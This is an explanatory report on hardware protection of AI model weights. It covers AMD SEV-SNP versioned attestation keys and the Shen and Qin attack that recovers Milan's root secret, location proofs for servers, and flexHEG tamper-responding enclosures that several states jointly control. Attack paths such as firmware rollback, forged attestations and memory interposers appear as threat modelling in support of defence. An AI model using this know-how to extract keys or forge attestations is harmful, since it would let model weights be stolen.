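AMD keeps its attestation key in a separate security processor, where a device on the memory bus cannot reach it. An attacker can instead try to break that processor's firmware. AMD expected some firmware versions to have flaws, so it designed SEV-SNP to prevent an attacker who breaks an old version from impersonating a new one.

AMD's earlier enclaves had a single attestation key for each chip, and the firmware version was just a number in the report. An attacker could install an old, vulnerable version, extract the key, and sign a report with any version number.

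SEV-SNP gives each firmware version its own attestation key, which it derives from a secret for that version. The secrets form a *hash chain*. If H is a one-way hash function and sᵥ is the secret for version v, then

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

The chain starts at version 255, whose secret is the root secret in the chip's fuses. For version 10, the chip applies H to the root secret 245 times, gives the firmware only the result, s₁₀, and blocks access to the root until the next restart.

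| The attacker has | Can compute | Cannot compute |
|---|---|---|
| s₉ | s₉, s₈, s₇ and so on | s₁₀ and above |
| s₁₀ | s₁₀, s₉, s₈ and so on | s₁₁ and above |
| The root secret, s₂₅₅ | Every version | – |

An attacker who breaks version 10 can hash s₁₀ to get s₉, but getting s₁₁ would require reversing H. If the flaw is fixed in version 11, a KMS can require version 11 or later and refuse every attestation the attacker can forge. AMD designed the chain to run downwards so that an updated machine can still produce attestations for an earlier version.

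The real derivation links three such chains, for the bootloader, the enclave firmware and the main processor's microcode. Its security depends on nobody obtaining the root secret.

### The attack on AMD's Milan processors

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard. Administrators can often rewrite that firmware remotely, through the controller that manages the server.

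Researchers had already extracted these secrets in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage, but that required opening the server, so AMD could treat it as a physical attack outside its threat model. But SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host administrator.

Shen and Qin combined two attacks:

- **MilanLaunchy** runs the attacker's own code on the security processor by going back to old firmware with a known flaw. The chip's first startup code is permanent and will still accept that firmware. Because of the hash chain, this gives the attacker only the secret for the oldest version, which a careful KMS refuses.
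- **BadFuse** then uses a gap in the protection of the chip's fuses to recover the root secret. The attacker can now compute the attestation key for every version, including versions that AMD has not released yet.

A KMS that requires the latest firmware will therefore accept the forged attestation. Updating the server doesn't help, because the attacker can reinstall the old firmware. Shen and Qin have published working code, so a developer should assume others can repeat the attack.

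*MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), an AMD security brief from 12 May, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that newer firmware prevents. That is true of a server that keeps running the newer firmware, but an attacker who controls the server can choose which firmware it runs.

The brief does not cover BadFuse, which Shen and Qin reported to AMD in April. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy. This argument is weak because AMD's 2021 fix left the old firmware usable and relied on the hash chain to make the old key useless. BadFuse breaks the hash chain, so the fix no longer protects attestation.

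The affected processors are as follows.

| Processors | MilanLaunchy | BadFuse |
|---|---|---|
| Milan (EPYC 7003 series) | Works with old firmware | Works |
| Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstations | Works with old firmware | Not relevant, as they lack versioned attestation keys |
| Newer servers (Zen 4 and Zen 5) | Does not work | Unclear |

Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors run an extra check on the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin ran their experiments only on Milan, so it is unclear whether the newer chips also have the gap that BadFuse uses. If they do, an attacker who found another way to run code on the security processor could extract the newer chips' root secrets too.

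Shen and Qin suggest blocking any later change to the fuses that hold the root secret, or deriving attestation keys from the firmware's contents as well as its version number. The second remedy would prevent two releases from sharing a version number and an updated machine from attesting to an earlier version. Most of these remedies require changes to the chip, so they would protect future processors rather than Milan.

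A KMS that guards valuable weights should refuse to release keys to any Milan processor. The policy change is small because AMD's certificates identify the processor generation, but anyone who rents or owns Milan servers would have to replace them.

### Proving where a machine is

A forger can put any measurement in a false attestation but cannot hide which chip the key came from, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to an identifier unique to one processor. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that this remains true after someone has stolen the key. A KMS can therefore check whether the processor belongs to an organisation it trusts to keep attackers away from the hardware.

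**Google's host registry** is the simplest version. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer extracts the processor's identifier from the attestation and looks it up in a public registry. The entry gives the machine's location and the date when Google last issued its attestation certificates. A server in an attacker's basement has no entry. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine into the attestation so that no one can substitute a genuine attestation from a different virtual machine. Flashbots has added the registry check to its verification software because it takes a single web request and is already available.

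**Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE)** is Intel's more general version. A server's owner signs a statement that it owns that particular machine, and the KMS compares the identifier in the statement with the one in the attestation. Any hosting company could do this, not only the largest clouds. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for the statement.

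POE's identifier changes when the owner resets the machine to its factory state. An owner can reset a server before selling it so the buyer cannot use the old endorsement. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the owner also records a permanent number for each processor and can use it to recognise the machine after a reset. Firmware updates do not change the identifier, so the owner does not have to sign a new statement for every patch.

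The software for POE is still at an early stage. Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that collects the identifiers in a post on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*.

**Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA)** uses a second security chip, the server's TPM, which records the software the machine loads at startup and signs the record. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that cloud companies certify the TPMs in their data centres. The enclave includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its attestation, and the verifier checks that the startup records from the enclave and the TPM agree.

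On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the TPM is a program the cloud company runs, so the customer has to trust the company to run it honestly. If the customer rents a whole server with a physical TPM, the evidence also covers the hypervisor. A verifier could then reject a hypervisor modified to spy on the enclave through side channels, which POE would not detect.

But Rezabek and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot forge the processor's signature. Someone with an extracted Intel key might rent a genuine cloud server, collect evidence from its TPM, and attach that evidence to a forged attestation containing the hash of the same TPM's key. To rule this out, a KMS should also check the processor's identifier.

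**The Proof of Cloud Alliance** inspects machines whose owners cannot or will not vouch for them. It maintains a shared database of approved hardware, and its members must approve each addition by majority vote. At its first ceremony, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb (zkVerify, 2025). Doing this for a data centre with thousands of servers would take a great deal of work. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Secret Network and Phala among the members. Both run services on enclaves, so they have an interest in which machines count as safe.

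**TEE Anchor**, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, lets any organisation issue certificates for the processors it manages. It is similar to POE but also covers AMD's enclaves and Arm's planned ones. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai tested the Arm version with an emulator because no suitable Arm hardware was available.

The schemes differ most in what they cost and whom they require a developer to trust, apart from the chip maker.

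| Scheme | Main cost | Whom the developer must also trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | One lookup, but it works only for Intel TDX in Google's cloud | Google |
| POE | An up-to-date inventory and a signed statement for each machine; Intel only | The owner who signs |
| DCEA | Access to a certified TPM, and about 0.3 to 0.55 seconds for its signature | The cloud company that certifies the TPM |
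| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A physical inspection and a vote for each machine | A majority of the members |
| TEE Anchor | About 5 milliseconds per check, and an up-to-date inventory | The organisation that signs |

The computation required hardly matters for a key that a server requests once, at startup. Keeping the inventory accurate is harder. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data-centre operator could move an endorsed machine to a place where an attacker can reach it. The machine would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the owner updated the inventory. So would a stolen server that nobody has reset. Week-long endorsements would limit the danger more than year-long ones, but the owner would have to confirm every week that each machine is still there.

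AMD can also give a registered cloud company its own attestation key, which shows that a machine belongs to that company. Shen and Qin note that the chip's ordinary attestation key protects this key on its way to the processor, so on Milan the company's key is probably no safer than the ordinary one.

### When the host is the adversary

Proof of location is most useful to a developer that rents servers from a cloud company with no interest in stealing the model. Without it, anyone who owns a suitable server can extract its attestation key at home and impersonate the cloud. Proof of location forces an attacker to get an interposer into a guarded building and onto one of the listed machines. Staff could still do this, but Rezabek and colleagues expect that the damage to a cloud company's reputation would outweigh anything it gained from the attack.

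Even in this favourable case, knowing where a machine is does not protect against the Milan attack. A hacker who takes over a cloud server's host software and can rewrite the server's firmware could extract the root secret without entering the building. The forged attestations would carry the identifier of a machine that really is in the data centre.

The proofs are less useful when the cloud company is also a party to the dispute. In the Gemini audit pilot, the enclave was supposed to hide the auditors' prompts from Google, which ran the machines. Google's registry could have confirmed that the machines belonged to Google, which the auditors already knew. An auditor in this position would need a different host, or an independent inspector who watches the hardware during the test.

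They help even less when a customer runs a developer's model on its own premises, as under the Weight Custody Manifest. An accurate endorsement would show that the processor belongs to the customer, the party the developer is worried about. By listing the customer's processors, the developer could stop outsiders from using a key extracted elsewhere, but the customer could still attach an interposer to a listed machine.

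Expiring permissions would not stop such a customer, because the manifest relies on approved software to wipe the model key when the permission runs out. A customer that has extracted the attestation key can receive the model key on an ordinary computer and keep it. It could also continue answering the broker's renewal requests so that the developer noticed nothing.

The developer could insist that the customer's servers be housed in a neutral company's data centre. That would make the location proofs useful again, but many of these customers chose their own premises because they do not want their data to leave the building. The alternative is to protect the hardware, for example with an enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it.

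A treaty presents the same problem on a larger scale. A state has authority over the data centres on its territory, so it could order a cloud company to let state engineers in and to keep signing endorsements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that a government could compel a company to cooperate without its customers finding out. The other states in the treaty therefore cannot rely on an endorsement from a company under that government's control.

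Foreign inspectors could use a scheme like TEE Anchor to certify the processors they have seen. Their certificates would be independent of the host state, but a certificate shows only that a processor was untouched on the day of the visit. Preventing a 15-minute attack afterwards would require seals, cameras or inspectors permanently on site.

### What a key holder can still do

Developers can limit which chips their key-release policies accept. Suppose a developer runs its model on 200 Intel servers. If its policy accepts any up-to-date Intel server, an attacker can use a key extracted from any such server in the world. If the policy accepts only the processors in those 200 servers, the attacker has to reach one of them. Blockchain networks moved toward such lists after the 2025 attacks, and Chuang and colleagues recommend them as the stricter alternative to accepting any machine in a known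 cloud.

The list slows repairs, because someone has to add a new processor before the KMS will release a key to it. It also requires the cloud company's help, since a customer who rents virtual machines usually cannot choose which physical server they run on. Google's registry is a broader list that includes all of Google's TDX hosts, so a key extracted from any of them would pass.

The KMS can also record which processor makes each request. If one processor requests the weight key five times in a day while its server has restarted only once, something is wrong. But this would catch only a careless forger, since one successful request is enough to steal the key.

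**A KMS can require evidence from two vendors.** Phala describes one that checks both an Intel attestation and a signature from a virtual TPM that Google has certified. The TPM's signature covers a hash of the Intel attestation. This link matters because the NVIDIA part of TEE.fail succeeded by combining evidence from two different computers. An attacker with an extracted Intel key would still need a matching signature from the TPM. In return, the developer has to trust Google, which runs the virtual TPM.

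Running the same job on separate Intel and AMD servers makes an audit score harder to forge, but it does not protect the weights, because a thief can attack the weaker server. To protect them, the KMS has to require evidence from both vendors about the same machine before it releases the key.

A developer that keeps its own list can revoke a compromised processor immediately. Waiting for the manufacturer takes longer. In 2022, Intel's updated checks arrived months after researchers had disclosed the flaw affecting Secret Network. On an Intel server with POE, the owner can also perform a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identity, so a forger can no longer use endorsements of the old one. Milan's root secret is fixed in the chip, so the only safe response is to stop accepting a compromised processor.

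Revocation works only if someone knows there is a reason to revoke. An attacker can install an interposer, extract the attestation key and remove the interposer, and the machine's later attestations will look normal. If a developer can no longer account for where a machine has been, it should therefore revoke the processor immediately, even without evidence of an attack.

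## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: keys under the control of several states

A state that hosts a foreign developer's model can order its own engineers to open the servers, and current enclaves would probably not protect the keys from them. For this situation, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware that would put each AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip's keys when someone breaks in, and let several states jointly decide which rules the chip enforces.

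ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The idea came from David Dalrymple, one of the four authors. In his original, stricter version, chips would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not work this way, partly because nobody should trust such new hardware without inspecting it. Their broader design, flexHEG for short, can either enforce rules or only produce evidence that the owner has followed them.

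### A chip that guards its own keys

A second, smaller chip called the *guarantee processor* sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It monitors what goes in and out, encrypts outgoing data, and can block work that breaks the rules. Its design would be public, so rival states could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory, so an attacker would have to break into it before attempting a TEE.fail-style tap on the memory bus.

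*Part II* of the series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the enclosure could detect a break-in. A fine conductive mesh runs through its walls, and a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if a drill cuts it. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If the mesh or another sensor detects an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the private key that identifies it. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. The alarm is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

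In another version, the device derives its key from tiny irregularities in the mesh, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. Sealing on SGX is similar, except that it derives the key from a secret in the chip's fuses. The mesh version needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a device would probably need active sensors too.

Cooling makes the enclosure harder to build, because an accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat that has to escape through it. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, Petrie and Aarne suggest options such as passing cooling air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe.

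### A model in another state's data centre

Suppose a developer in state A lets state B run the developer's model on 1,000 flexHEG devices in B's data centre. The developer wants to keep the weights secret and the safeguards against misuse on. B wants to keep its prompts private and does not want A to be able to take the model away. Petrie and colleagues call this *controlled deployment*. The pieces they describe could be combined as follows.

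1. Both states monitor the factory, and each publishes a list of the devices' public keys. If the lists match, neither state has slipped in a key of its own.
2. B's devices prove which firmware and rules they are running.
3. A guarantee processor at the developer's end encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key separately for each of the 1,000 devices.
4. B's guarantee processors decrypt the weights inside their enclosures and run the model only with the required safeguards.
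5. If B's engineers open an enclosure, it wipes its private key. That device can no longer decrypt the weights, while the other 999 carry on.

The developer's own chips could enforce a matching rule by blocking any unencrypted transfer of the weights to an outside device. This would close a gap in confidential inference, where unencrypted copies of the weights may remain from training.

A large model has to run on several devices, so the devices also need to encrypt the traffic between them. Each guarantee processor generates a session key and sends it, encrypted, to the devices on an approved list. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. To save work, each device uses a single session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one device can therefore read whatever that device's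 partners send to any recipient.

### Who approves new rules

Each device stores the public keys of n approvers and accepts new firmware or rules only if at least k of them have signed. Unlike the members of a CCF consortium, the approvers hold no shares of a secret that they could combine to rebuild the key to the weights. But k of them could sign firmware that outputs the weights, so a developer would want its own government's signature to always be required.

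Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest requiring every approver's signature, with a small number of major states or blocs as approvers. They expect that a major state would not join if the others could outvote it, since the others might pass a rule that slowed a type of chip only that state used. Smaller states could share one vote. The drawback is that a new safety rule passes only if the least worried approver agrees.

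An owner might avoid a stricter rule by never installing it, so each update expires after a limited time, such as three months. The device then stops until it receives another. Updates can arrive by any route, including on a disk, so an isolated data centre does not need an internet connection.

If the firmware on B's devices expires on 31 March and the approvers sign a fix for a flaw in the safeguards on 1 February, B can keep running the flawed version for another two months. A one-month firmware lifetime would shorten the delay but also give the approvers less time to settle a dispute.

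### When the approvers disagree

If the approvers cannot agree on an update by 31 March, every device stops. Any approver could use this threat to demand concessions. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could also refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current firmware. With three approvers, all of whom must sign any new rule, the number required for an extension has the following effects.

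| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can stop every device | Who can secretly keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | All three together |

The last column matters if, say, all three approvers sign a stricter rule after an accident, but one of them also signs an extension of the old firmware and installs it in a hidden data centre. The devices there cannot detect that a newer rule exists.

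Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a tamper-proof device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research. One difficulty is that the cloning problem recurs. A state would need a spare in case its device failed, and a spare with the same key could sign the conflicting update unless the two devices shared a counter.

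Losing an approver's key would be worse. If every approver must sign, no new rule could ever pass, because even an update to replace the lost key would need that key's signature. Extensions would keep the old firmware running, but nobody could patch it. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so the other approvers could have the power to replace a lost key, though they could also use it to expel a state.

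A device also can't distinguish a willing signature from a coerced one. Requiring every signature makes approval hard to coerce, because the coercer needs all the approvers, but pressure on just one is enough to block a security patch.

B's position under controlled deployment is therefore weaker than it seems. Petrie and colleagues describe B's access to the model as "irrevocable", but if B's devices need regular updates and B is not an approver, the approvers can end that access within three months by letting the firmware expire.

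A *baseline ruleset* would solve this. A device with expired firmware would fall back to a short list of permitted uses, such as running models that the approvers had already accepted. B could then keep using A's model but might not be able to train a large one of its own. The approvers could not reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a flaw in it might remain permanently. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline ruleset too difficult for early versions.

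### Licences for individual chips

Several proposals would instead require each chip to have an *operating licence*, a signed permission to run until a certain date. The authority switches off a chip by withholding its next licence rather than by sending an order to stop, which the owner could block. The Weight Custody Manifest also uses expiry this way, but applies it to a single model's key, not a whole chip.

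Licences let an authority disable a stolen or missing chip without affecting any others, which also makes them easier to abuse. A state that controls licences can stop its rival's chips while its own keep running. If it instead lets shared firmware expire, its own chips stop too, unless it has found a way around the rules. States might therefore accept expiring firmware more readily than licences.

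Who can stop a chip depends on how many states must sign its licence, as it does with extensions of the firmware.

A chip need not shut down completely when its licence expires. Ansari describes a RAND design in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance. Gomes would also restrict what a chip can do after a missed check-in instead of turning it off immediately.

In an earlier design by Petrie, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each count down a usage allowance. 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Like an allowance counted in tokens, this usage allowance needs no clock, but an owner could save it up by secretly leaving chips idle.

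### False alarms, failed parts and lost keys

Petrie and Aarne want false tamper alarms to be rare but do not give an acceptable rate. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips in separate enclosures, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in any year. About 100 enclosures would wipe their keys each year, or about two a week. Even if each alarm also destroyed the chip, an operator could probably tolerate those losses. The greater danger is that a single event or defect, such as an earthquake or a bad batch of sensors, sets off thousands of alarms at once.

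Ordinary breakdowns are much more frequent. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

A technician cannot open an enclosure to replace a part without setting off the alarm. If each chip has its own enclosure, the operator can discard the whole unit instead. An enclosure around a rack of 72 chips would be quicker to design and could contain spare chips that take over when others fail, but the operator would lose all 72 chips to a single false alarm. Spares are also less suited to networks such as Google's grid of accelerators, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the rest.

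Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a device as broken and then take its time trying to extract the keys.

The proposal has no way to recover a wiped key, so the owner needs another copy of the data, encrypted for a different device. If one of B's 1,000 devices fails, somebody has to encrypt the model's data key for the replacement device. If only the developer can do this, B's access will gradually disappear as its chips wear out, unless A keeps cooperating. If B's surviving devices can do it, B is independent, but the developer can no longer limit the number of copies. The two states could compromise by letting B's devices add a replacement only after the trusted facility certifies that it has destroyed the failed one.

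For data that exists only on B's devices, such as logs or a model that B is training, B should encrypt every saved copy for several devices in different buildings.

### Would the enclosure hold against a state?

Four products currently have the highest rating under the American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

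They reply that an enclosure need not be unbreakable, as long as the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits. Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would add to the risk of getting caught. This is a good answer for a treaty that limits training, because a state would have to break into thousands of devices without anyone noticing. It is much weaker for protecting model weights because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, stealing a model may take only one compromised device.

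Their plan for checking production shows the difference. Inspectors would take apart and test one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a factory has sabotaged n devices, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

That is 63% for 1,000 sabotaged devices and 0.1% for a single device. Randomly allocating devices to customers would help, since a thief could not be sure of receiving the sabotaged one.

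### The off switch and the chips outside

Ansari considers the objection to remote disablement more political than technical, because many states will refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. Aarne and Petrie reply that the design can require several states to act together, and that governments should use it only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices. The design can also leave out enforcement, so that chips only prove what they have done. Leaving out enforcement is the strongest reply, but it would also remove the rule that B's devices run the model only with its safeguards on.

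Aarne and Petrie themselves expect an agreement based only on verification to be more stable. In their simplified model of two rival states, neither gains by breaking the agreement if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1

Here U is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If U = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement is stable as long as w is below 74%. If U = 2, the limit falls to 56%.

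Enforced rules could push w above the limit, since a state that found a way around them would pull ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. If chips only report on their use, the rival can respond as soon as it notices. The values are assumptions, but the argument about enforced rules does not depend on them.

Many chips would also remain outside the scheme, including older accelerators, gaming GPUs and any that a state makes in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose that governments register the powerful ones, inspect data centres and use intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones. They accept that criminals will always find small amounts of computing power, but argue that criminals would lack the strongest models, whose weights would stay encrypted inside the scheme. This argument holds only if no enclosure leaks and no developer publishes the weights of a comparable model.

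### How soon it could exist

Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG hardware built into new accelerators would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding it to the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and the previous generation would stay useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work started in December 2026, the older chips would be displaced between mid-2030 and late 2034.

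They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction, which leaves only additions to existing hardware.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement network card | It handles data moving between servers, and firms other than the accelerator's maker can build it | Cloud companies would have to replace cards and software of their own |
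| Plug-in card | Easy to add | An attacker may be able to feed it false data |
| New firmware for processors already in the accelerator | No new hardware | It needs the manufacturer's help, and a well-timed voltage disturbance can defeat some chips' signature checks |
| Software in existing enclaves | Quickest | It can record what ran but cannot stop the owner from running something else |

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card. They outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million that could deliver a working system in two to four years if integration proves easy. The first version would use seals and cameras for physical protection. These reveal tampering but do not wipe keys, so this version would be better at verifying how a state trains its models than at protecting weights in another state's data centre.

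Existing prototypes cover only small parts of the design. One measures an accelerator's power use to check what it is doing. Another is AICert, which Mithril Security developed with the non-profit Future of Life Institute. It uses security hardware in existing servers to produce a signed record of how a model was trained. A user could check this record for signs that someone had added a back door during fine-tuning. AICert belongs in the last row of the table, and it does not test a tamper-responding enclosure or joint control by several states.

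In April 2026, Ansari rated the guarantee processor and hardware off switches as technically plausible but still needing research and development. Ansari gave the lowest rating, "speculative", to joint cryptographic control of training by several parties. It had no prototype, and nobody had worked out how to manage the keys, choose the signatories or handle a signatory that fails to respond. Ansari also noted that nobody had published how much performance would drop if all of a chip's data passed through a guarantee processor.

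Gomes sees adoption as a bigger obstacle than engineering. NVIDIA designs most frontier chips and TSMC makes them, so the scheme depends on the cooperation of very few companies.

Those companies have had little legal reason to start. Petrie and colleagues hoped that American export controls would create demand. A January 2025 rule would have required some foreign data centres to protect model weights even from employees with physical access, but the US government withdrew it that May. The Future of Life Institute has urged the United States to require continuous licensing and tamper-resistant modules for chips that power certain frontier models. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute but relies on developers to report their own figures. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any government has required flexHEG-style hardware or any manufacturer has begun building it into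 an accelerator.
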